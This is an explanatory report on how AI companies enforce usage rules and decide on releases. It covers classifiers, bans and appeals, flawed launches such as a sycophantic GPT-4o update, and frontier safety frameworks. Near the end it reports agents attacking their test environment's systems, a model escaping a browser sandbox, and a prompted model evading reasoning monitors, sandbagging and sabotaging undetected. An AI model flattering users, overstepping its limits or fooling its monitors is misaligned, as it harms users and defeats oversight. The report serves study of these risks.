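The most impressive result is the reduction in computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at about 1%, which makes it practical to check every conversation. The company also says the new refusal rate is 87% lower than the original. That compares 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, an estimate from 5,000 conversations that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for the older design,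 so the reduction in refusals may be closer to a third.

The breach rates are also based on few cases, with one serious breach in 198,000 attempts on the new system and 13 in 695,000 on the old. Nobody in the testing programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against the new system. After substantial effort, expert testers outside the programme found some such attacks against the version with a small and a larger classifier.

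These results cover only weapons of mass destruction, for which a specialist can usually judge whether an answer is dangerous. The method may be much less useful against deceptive campaigns, because a classifier that sees only one conversation can't tell whether a customer owns ten supposedly independent websites. Each probe is also trained on one model's internal numbers, so Anthropic would need a new probe for every model it protected this way. It has recently released a model every four weeks.

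### Retraining the model

A company can also train the main model to apply the rule itself, as OpenAI does with a method it calls deliberative alignment. In outline, a model is given the relevant policy and answers difficult requests, and a grader selects the answers that apply the policy well. Training on those answers teaches the model to reason the same way without being shown the policy. OpenAI says this has made its reasoning models safer than their predecessors in several respects.

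A rule trained into a model applies without an extra check on each conversation, even where the company can't run a filter, such as on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. But training can fail badly against a determined attacker. In Anthropic's test with 10,000 attacks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked only 14% without classifiers. The test included many of the most effective attacks of the time, so the figure doesn't measure how the model treated ordinary harmful requests.

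Training is hard to correct. If a new model refuses ordinary chemistry questions, or answers dangerous ones, engineers can't fix it by deleting a sentence. They have to find better examples, train the model again and check that nothing else has become worse. Until they finish, the company has to rely on its prompts and classifiers.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when few people break the rule. The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe any company's system.

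Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a model each day, and 1 in 100,000 breaks a certain rule, for a total of 1,000 violations. A filter that catches 95% of violations flags 950 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations, it adds about 100,000 false flags. The share of flags that are correct, known as the filter's precision, is 950 out of roughly 101,000, or about 1%.

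The company then runs a second check on everything the filter flagged. This check keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 99% of the false ones, leaving about 855 true flags and 1,000 false ones. Precision rises to 46%, but the company now misses 145 of the 1,000 violations instead of 50.

The second check also makes human review practical. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, reviewing everything flagged by the first filter alone would take about 1,050 people working eight-hour days. With the second check, it would take about 20.

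A second check works this well only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both wrongly flag an innocent question about pesticides, the second check doesn't correct the error. This is one reason to combine a probe with an ordinary classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. They also found that a probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

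At 46%, more than half the flags are still wrong. That may be acceptable if the company only blocks an answer, since the user loses a little time and can rephrase the question. But closing accounts over a single flag would hurt about 1,000 innocent people every day.

Waiting for several flags on the same account before acting would help some users more than others. A toxicologist or security researcher might set off the filter every working day, while most other people never would. Repeated flags are therefore weaker evidence against specialists whose work most resembles prohibited use.

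Some rules can be checked more exactly. Anthropic compares uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse material, which should produce far fewer false alarms than judging what somebody meant. Such matches led to 12,614 of its 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. A classifier that looks for previously unidentified material led to another 2,018.

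### Warnings, bans and appeals

Anthropic can warn users who break its rules, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their accounts. It finds violations through its own detection systems and user reports, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). For businesses that use the API, it bases warnings on violations across the whole account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A few customers who break the rules can therefore cause a business to receive a warning, although the user profiles introduced in October 2026 should make it easier to single out those customers.

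Users can't count on a warning before they lose access. According to *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on the developer site DEV, Anthropic promises a warning on a help page, but only in a passage about content reports and removal requests. Elsewhere the company says it may warn people.

A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, and can still delete the account or download at least some of its data. People whose organisation is on hold can ask for a review even if their own account is in good standing. Anthropic warns on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal.

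Anthropic publishes figures on its bans and appeals every six months. The figures below come from its *Platform Security* (2025), an August 2025 update, and the January and July editions of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
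| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Besides banning people for using Claude for harm, Anthropic bans them for breaking its terms of service or signing up from a country where it doesn't offer Claude. The two 2026 editions list these other grounds alongside the usage policy, whereas the 2025 reports mention only the usage policy, so some of the increase could come from counting more kinds of ban. The totals don't show the number of bans for each reason.

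Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, it reversed about 11%, or 42,000 accounts. In *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 took the latest figures as evidence that appeals are almost useless. The article appeared in October, during a wave of complaints from developers who had lost their accounts, and argued that most people who appeal depend on Claude for their work.

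A low success rate for appeals could mean that reviewers ignore good appeals, or that most of the bans were correct. The rise to 11% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes in 2026, or that it became more willing to admit them. The error rate among appeals can't be applied to all bans, because about 97% of banned users never appealed. Many of them were probably spammers with hundreds of accounts, but some may have been innocent people who gave up or didn't know they could appeal.

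### Acting on suspicion

Anthropic's policy now requires less certainty before the company acts against a user. In 2023, Anthropic could act if it "discovered" a violation. The September 2025 version used "learn", and since November 12, 2026, the policy has let Anthropic act if it "suspects" one. Rijo noticed that the new version also adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit on access, though the 2023 text had already mentioned warnings.

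There is a good case for the change. Someone who uses a model to run a scam or break into a network can do a lot of damage while investigators are still checking the evidence. Anthropic can rarely be certain what a user intended, and a classifier flag is only grounds for suspicion. The company already says on its help page that it warns people when it believes their prompts break the rules, so the new wording may just describe more accurately what it was already doing.

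The drawback is that the policy sets no clear minimum of evidence for "suspect". Anthropic can close an account on suspicion, and the policy requires no stronger evidence for that than for a warning. In the illustrative example, most flags that passed both checks would still be wrong. Users who lose their accounts by mistake must appeal through a form and wait for a reply, perhaps without a tool they need for work.

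Under the new policy, being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". The previous version described blocking outputs when a user's inputs violated the policy, so a biologist whose request was blocked could have concluded that she had broken a rule. Filters often block more than the policy forbids, and Anthropic now offers looser ones to some users whose work it has checked. But the phrase "by itself" still allows repeated blocks to be treated as grounds for suspicion.

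Speed matters most for measures that Anthropic can easily undo. It could limit an account within seconds of a serious flag and have a person review the evidence before closing the account permanently. If the company had enough reviewers, this would still inconvenience innocent people, but for hours rather than months. Publishing how long appeals take and how many bans received human review would help outsiders judge whether the system was fair.

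Anthropic also has a financial interest in whom it bans. In its IPO filing, it estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and it warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic has more reason to check carefully before banning a large business than before banning an individual, because a mistake would lose it a valuable contract rather than a single subscription.

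## Features that shipped before their rules were settled

Filters and bans only help once a company has decided what to forbid. When a feature is new, the company has to decide before anyone knows how people will use it. Between March 2025 and the following winter, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, released four products or updates that they soon had to explain, restrict or withdraw.

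### Ghibli portraits and fake receipts

On March 25, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users make and edit images with GPT-4o, then its main model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) set out the rules. The model would refuse to imitate the style of a living artist, and users could not edit uploaded photographs of children. They could depict adult public figures who had not opted out, whereas OpenAI had tried to block all images of public figures in its earlier DALL·E models.

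Joanne Jang, who led model behaviour at OpenAI, explained the looser approach in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post on the blog Reservoir Samples. OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to rules aimed at specific harms. A model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier, which implied that being heavy was offensive. A swastika can belong in a history lesson, so OpenAI tried to identify harmful uses of the symbol instead of banning it. OpenAI kept stricter rules for people under 18.

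OpenAI's tests suggest that preventing more unsafe images also means refusing more acceptable requests. On difficult requests written by outside red-teamers, its filters alone let through unsafe images in 4.5% of cases and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, unsafe images fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%.

Within two days, users were turning photographs and memes into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, adopted a Ghibli-style profile picture. The rule about living artists did not make clear whether this was allowed. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, ChatGPT granted some Ghibli requests and refused others. When a reporter tried the tool for Axios' *ChatGPT's new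 image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025), most refusals came after ChatGPT had drawn most of the picture.

OpenAI then clarified that it allowed "broader studio styles" but not those of individual living artists. The distinction is awkward because much of what people recognise as Ghibli is the work of Hayao Miyazaki, a living artist who was then 84. On March 28 the White House joined in with a picture of a Dominican woman crying, according to GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*.

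Users also made convincing fake receipts. OpenAI told TechRadar that it acts against violations and that every image carries metadata identifying it as AI-generated (*ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*). An employer checking an expense claim may see only a printout, which has no metadata. OpenAI had listed photographic realism and reliable text among the model's new abilities, so forged documents were a predictable use.

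### An update that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version praised almost everything. It told a user who asked about opening a soggy cereal café that the idea "has potential". The Model Spec, OpenAI's behaviour specification, already had a section against such flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

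OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review in unusual detail. The company ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff also tried the model by hand. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's.

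None of the tests required for launch measured flattery. The automated results were good, and users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some staff who had tried it said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' reactions and later called the decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test shared a weakness with the training, since both relied partly on whether users liked the model's answers. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. For this update, it added scores based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

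The staff warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In the A/B test, users of the new version had been more likely to come back each day.

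OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce small updates and planned to let volunteers try some models earlier.

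The rollback only partly solved the problem. Altman said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and the rollback restored one of them, from late March. OpenAI kept that version because an older model would have been worse at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI released GPT-5, a less flattering default model, in August.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, so it can't be the only cause of these cases. They suggest that correcting the most obvious flattery left a slower and more serious harm in place.

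### Two kinds of permission in Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on September 30, 2025. *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (Jackson, 2025) reported that day that copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners opted out. Real people were supposed to appear only if they had opted in by recording a verified "cameo".

Users soon made videos of Pikachu, Mario and SpongeBob SquarePants, including one of SpongeBob giving a speech as a dictator, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2*. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. On October 3, three days after the launch, Altman announced in *Sora update #1* that copyright holders would get controls closer to the opt-in system for people. He also said he hoped to share revenue with those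 who allowed their characters to appear.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) did not list copyrighted characters among its specific risk areas. The omission was hardly an oversight, since OpenAI had chosen an opt-out rule and Altman wrote that the company had discussed the matter at length before launch. OpenAI either misjudged how copyright owners would react or decided to launch and see how they did.

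The rule for real people was stricter but did not always work. The actor Bryan Cranston complained to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, after Sora reproduced his voice and likeness without his consent. On October 20, SAG-AFTRA (2025) published a joint statement with OpenAI, Cranston and several agencies, in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

Users could also depict dead people, including Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking. OpenAI paused videos of King on October 16, only after his family saw the videos and his daughter Bernice objected. The company acknowledged a free speech interest in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control, according to CP24's *OpenAI’s Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025).

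OpenAI limited Sora to invited users at first, but the app still had a million downloads in under five days, as *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025) noted.

At launch, OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs showing real people. But by March 2026, users could make videos from such photographs if they attested that the people had consented, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. The rule now depended partly on users telling the truth. OpenAI published these rules on March 23 and announced the next day that it would discontinue Sora to simplify its product range, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported.

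### Grok and photographs of real people

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok to undress a real person in a photograph. Some did this with photographs of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children.

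X said in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Blaming users has some merit, since nobody prosecutes a camera maker for what its customers photograph, but Grok produced the images itself at users' request. The company could therefore have stopped many of them before people could spread them on X.

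xAI promised to improve its safeguards. Months later, the platform still hosted sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), published in June.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports covered Grok, although X had built it into the site. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

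Regulators moved more slowly than OpenAI had in its own cases. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026 that could lead to a fine of £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In October, Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on it. The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle doubts that a new ban is better than enforcing the rules Europe already had.

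The table compares the cases, with Sora's rules for characters separate from its rules for people. Except for Grok, the times run from launch to the company's first announced correction or clarification.

| Launch | Rule at launch | What happened | Company's response | Time taken | Gap in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o images | No living artists' styles | Users copied Studio Ghibli | Said studio styles were allowed | 2 days | Rule unclear about studios |
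| GPT-4o update | Model should not flatter | It praised users excessively | Withdrew it and promised new tests | 3 days | No launch test for flattery; staff doubts overruled |
| Sora 2: characters | Allowed unless owners opted out | Users made videos of famous characters | Promised owners more control | 3 days | Owners' objections misjudged or accepted |
| Sora 2: people | Consent required | Users depicted King and Cranston | Paused King; strengthened safeguards | 16 days for King, 20 for Cranston | Leaky filters; unclear treatment of the dead |
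| Grok photo editing | Users answer for illegal content | Users undressed adults and children | Promised to improve | Deepfakes still online after months | Grok missing from X's risk reports |

### What testing could have found

Testers could have found the most serious of these failures in an afternoon. They could have asked Grok, in one sentence, to undress someone in a photograph, and tried a long list of actors' names and voices on Sora 2. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released its sycophantic update.

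OpenAI tested how Sora handled real people. In a test set, its safeguards stopped 98.4% of attempts to make sexual content using someone's likeness. That is a good score, but at that rate about 16 of every 1,000 such attempts would have succeeded.

Other problems were harder to test for. A red-teamer could have checked whether GPT-4o could draw in the Ghibli style, but probably couldn't have predicted that people would use it mainly for that. Altman wrote that Sora's users each made far more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences. Rights holders' reactions also depend on what the public makes, though OpenAI could have consulted more of them beforehand.

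The effects of flattery on vulnerable people fall somewhere in between. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested an earlier model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." But estimating how many people were at risk required a large sample of real conversations. After launching GPT-5, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. Many of them may have been ill for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

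Even then, with wide use, only people who looked for the problem could see it. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 suggests that the company has learned from its earlier launches. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) identifies more convincing deepfakes as the main new danger. The company checks an uploaded photograph together with the request, since the two can each look harmless but produce a malicious edit when combined. It also says it revised its tests after studying how harm occurred in real use.

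On prompts written to break the rules, the stronger of the two new image models showed the user a forbidden image 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for the previous version. The difference was not statistically significant, so the new model may be no safer. The test categories OpenAI listed covered sexual content, violence and fabricated images of real people, but not artists' styles or copyrighted characters, so a good score would not have predicted the Ghibli craze.

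### The case for learning by release

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a product, watches how people use it, and changes the product and its rules in response. The best argument for this is that a company can learn some of what it needs to write good rules only after release. Testers look for the problems they can imagine, and they are a small and unusual group compared with hundreds of millions of users. A company that kept testing until it had no more questions might learn little from the extra months.

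Caution also has drawbacks that are easy to miss. A history teacher whose request is wrongly refused may simply give up, whereas an offensive image ends up in the news. Jang argued that staff are therefore drawn to broad bans, which feel safe and are easy to write, and that people at AI companies should not decide what everyone else may create. On this view, companies are meant to change rules after release. Doing so also lets people get used to a new ability, and lets companies make their mistakes, before the models become more powerful.

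This argument is strongest for GPT-4o's images. Few people could have said in advance where a ban on imitating artists should stop, and OpenAI answered the question within two days. Some of the burden fell on illustrators who objected to the answer and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. But OpenAI could still change the rule, and millions of people had enjoyed making the pictures.

OpenAI reversed the flattering update quickly because annoyed users complained in public. Someone who believes that ChatGPT has helped them discover a world-changing formula is much less likely to complain, and may even press thumbs-up. User feedback is therefore weakest at catching harms that feel pleasant to the user. Although OpenAI could restore an old model in a day, doing so would not undo the deaths or the months people had spent in a delusion.

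With Sora and Grok, much of the harm fell on people who had not used the product. A union and talent agencies backed Cranston, but a schoolgirl whose classmate uploads her photograph has no such support and may not know that the resulting picture exists. Deleting a post does not delete the copies, and OpenAI's shutdown of Sora in April 2026 did not solve this problem either. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that civil society groups criticised the lack of redress for the remaining harm.

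The Grok case also shows that a company can release a product without learning much from it. One tester could have told xAI everything it learned from thousands of abusive images about undressing people in photographs. Iterative deployment requires someone to watch for harm and a company willing to act on it, and a safety team of two or three people could not have monitored much.

A company can learn from releasing a product and still protect people who have not agreed to take part. It can start with a strict rule where a mistake would be permanent, then relax it as evidence comes in. OpenAI did this in March 2025 when it banned edits to photographs of children and said it would consider later whether it could safely allow them. Some parents had to wait to make cartoons of their children, but this inconvenience, though real, was small compared with the harm Grok's images did to the children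 in them.

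## How labs judge whether a capability is safe to release

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, but withdrawing a model would not undo an attack with a biological weapon that the model had helped someone build. Companies therefore use their frontier safety frameworks to judge before release whether a model could help cause harm on that scale. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The details vary, but most of these companies reach a decision in much the same way.

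### From a danger to a decision

A company first describes the paths by which its model could lead to severe harm. METR found that the most common were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each path, the company sets a capability threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its main thresholds as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause the harm. One might be guiding someone with an ordinary science degree through making a known pathogen.

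Staff then test whether the model has reached the threshold. To find the most it can do, they give it tools and extra computing time, as an attacker might. They also need a margin for error, because they may have missed something and the next version may be more capable. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which a model should reach some time before the real ones. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. The company switched to informal estimates in 2024 because it couldn't predict abilities that precisely.

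If the model has reached the threshold, or might have, the company chooses safeguards to prevent harm. Refusal training and classifiers make the model harder to misuse. Security measures stop thieves from copying its weights, the numbers that make up the model, and running it without any filters.

Labs then judge the remaining risk. Google DeepMind considers how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access, how often people have attempted such misuse before, and what other public models can already do. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Anthropic asks whether the benefits justify it. None of the three frameworks compared below gives a figure for acceptable risk. Someone with authority then signs off on the decision.

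### Inability and containment

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025 allowed the company to release a model if the model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if Anthropic had installed the required safeguards and checked that the model didn't need stronger ones.

Where possible, showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is better than relying on filters. If experts can't get useful help with a weapon from a model that has no filters, a criminal who gets past the filters probably can't either. But this evidence depends on how thoroughly the experts test the model. Anthropic admitted in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that some of its tests had left out standard techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. A model might also do badly on the tests on purpose.

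The other argument is that the model has the ability but safeguards contain it, either because people can't get at it or because the company would catch them in time. The evidence for this goes out of date, since somebody may find a new jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards, a month after release. The company therefore has to keep testing, monitoring and repairing the safeguards. Containment hardly works for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

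Companies increasingly need to argue that a model's dangerous abilities are contained, because those abilities overlap with useful ones. A model that can find security flaws for the engineers who fix them can also find them for criminals. Once the model is good enough at this, the company can't honestly say the model lacks the ability, and must either contain the ability or hold the model back.

### The three frameworks compared

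Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, less than five months after a complete rewrite. It was the fifth version of the year, so Anthropic changes its framework for severe risks much more often than its usage policy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI said it needed an approach that extended beyond it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
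|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; AI research and loss of control |
| Levels | Vary by danger | High and Critical | "Tracked" for significant harm, "critical" for severe harm |
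| Main safeguards | Filters, vetted access and security for weapons; close monitoring of internal AI work for automated research | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Safeguards for each danger, plus a written safety case at critical levels |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a staff group | "The appropriate governance function" |
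| Who can object | Board, Long-Term Benefit Trust and staff | Board and its Safety and Security Committee | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| What outsiders learn | Risk reports every three to six months | Test findings with each major model | Governments may hear of serious unmitigated risks |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar first thresholds for weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask whether a model would significantly help people with only a basic technical background. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind asks about people with low to medium resources.

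A model crosses Anthropic's next threshold if it can take the place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can do all the work without human help when connected to laboratory equipment.

Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. Hacking ability was one reason it added strict filters to Fable 5, but no threshold required them. Under OpenAI's framework, the same kind of ability can stop a release.

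The companies also apply safeguards at different times. OpenAI requires them during development for models that reach its Critical level. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before an external release, because it considers background checks and access limits enough to deal with its own staff. For models that could speed up AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk use inside the company.

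Anthropic lists its own plans beside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It plans to keep its protections against new biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It recommends that the industry make models secure enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal them, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

### What Anthropic puts in a risk report

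A system card describes one model, while a risk report covers all of Anthropic's public models and the riskiest internal ones. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026 and another, with redactions, in August. Each report sets out the dangers, the test results and the safeguards, estimates the risk that remains, and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also review the models it has started using internally since the last report and say whether the decisions to use them still seem reasonable.

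At its recent pace of one model every four weeks, Anthropic will release about three to six models between reports. It has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Otherwise, it can release the model under an earlier report's reasoning. Anthropic decides whether a model meets that threshold, so it also decides how often it has to publish a separate analysis.

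OpenAI staff write internal reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the company promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish its findings when it releases each frontier model. These findings give readers evidence about the model they are about to use, but less about the company's overall risks.

### Who can stop a release

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report and on any releases that depend on it. The officer, an employee, also interprets the policy. In October 2024, co-founder Jared Kaplan took over the job from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Co-founders know the technology well, but they also have a lot to lose from a delay.

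Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to balance this. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and it can choose some of the directors. The chief executive and the officer send the Trust their decision after they approve a risk report, so it usually isn't the one deciding. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

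The Trust and the board must both approve a report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the dangers other companies' models already pose. Otherwise, the Trust's power over the board probably matters most, since a board can replace a chief executive.

Anthropic's employees can also object, though none of them can stop a release. The company must show the unredacted report to at least 200 of them, which would make a bad decision hard to hide, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

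At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them. In September 2024, when OpenAI chose the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter to lead the committee, it said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This looks like a stronger check than the Trust's, but outsiders can rarely see it being used. OpenAI's two announcements about releasing its Astra model in September 2026 gave the company's reasons but did not name who had approved the decision.

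### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. The danger was that someone without specialist training might use it to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had set its threshold at a model that could "significantly help" someone who had, for instance, an undergraduate science degree to make such a weapon.

In October 2024, Anthropic's policy used AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. All of the company's models were at level 2. A model that crossed the weapons threshold needed level 3, with tighter security and stronger protection against misuse.

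In one test in Claude Opus 4's system card, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The average score was 25% for those with only the internet, 42% for those who also had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for those with Opus 4. The written threshold did not specify how large an improvement counted as significant.

Anthropic concluded that it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had for earlier models. It did not conclude that the model had crossed it. Since 2024, its policy had required positive evidence that a model was far enough below a threshold, so doubt was enough reason to act. This burden of proof is sensible, because proof of danger might otherwise come from the first successful attack.

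Anthropic therefore applied level 3 as a precaution. It used classifiers trained to block help with weapons, offered rewards for finding jailbreaks, and strengthened its security against theft. Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at level 2.

Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the range of threats covered by the level 3 security standard. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using a jailbreak, not theft by the few employees capable of it. That is plausible, but the timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic couldn't meet the old standard.

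Anthropic's policy also required a follow-up assessment of the remaining risk, to confirm that Opus 4 did not need protections beyond level 3. Anthropic decided that it didn't. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had the final decision.

### GPT-6 Astra: safeguards after proof

OpenAI was in a similar position on August 7, 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) quotes two conditions for the Critical threshold, either of which is enough. The model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a goal.

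When OpenAI tested Astra, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

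On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. It released Astra two days later. Because OpenAI could no longer argue that the model lacked dangerous capabilities, the decision depended entirely on the safeguards.

OpenAI had to guard against the model's own actions as well as misuse by its users. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI therefore recreated the conditions of that test, with tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do this in 56% of tests, while Astra did not try in any.

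Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts about hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers to catch some of the attempts that Astra doesn't refuse. Another system of classifiers monitors Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI also makes Astra more cautious with accounts it considers risky, and it initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

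On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in this last safeguard. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. When OpenAI prompted it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI had to prompt this behaviour, and its other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break restrictions.

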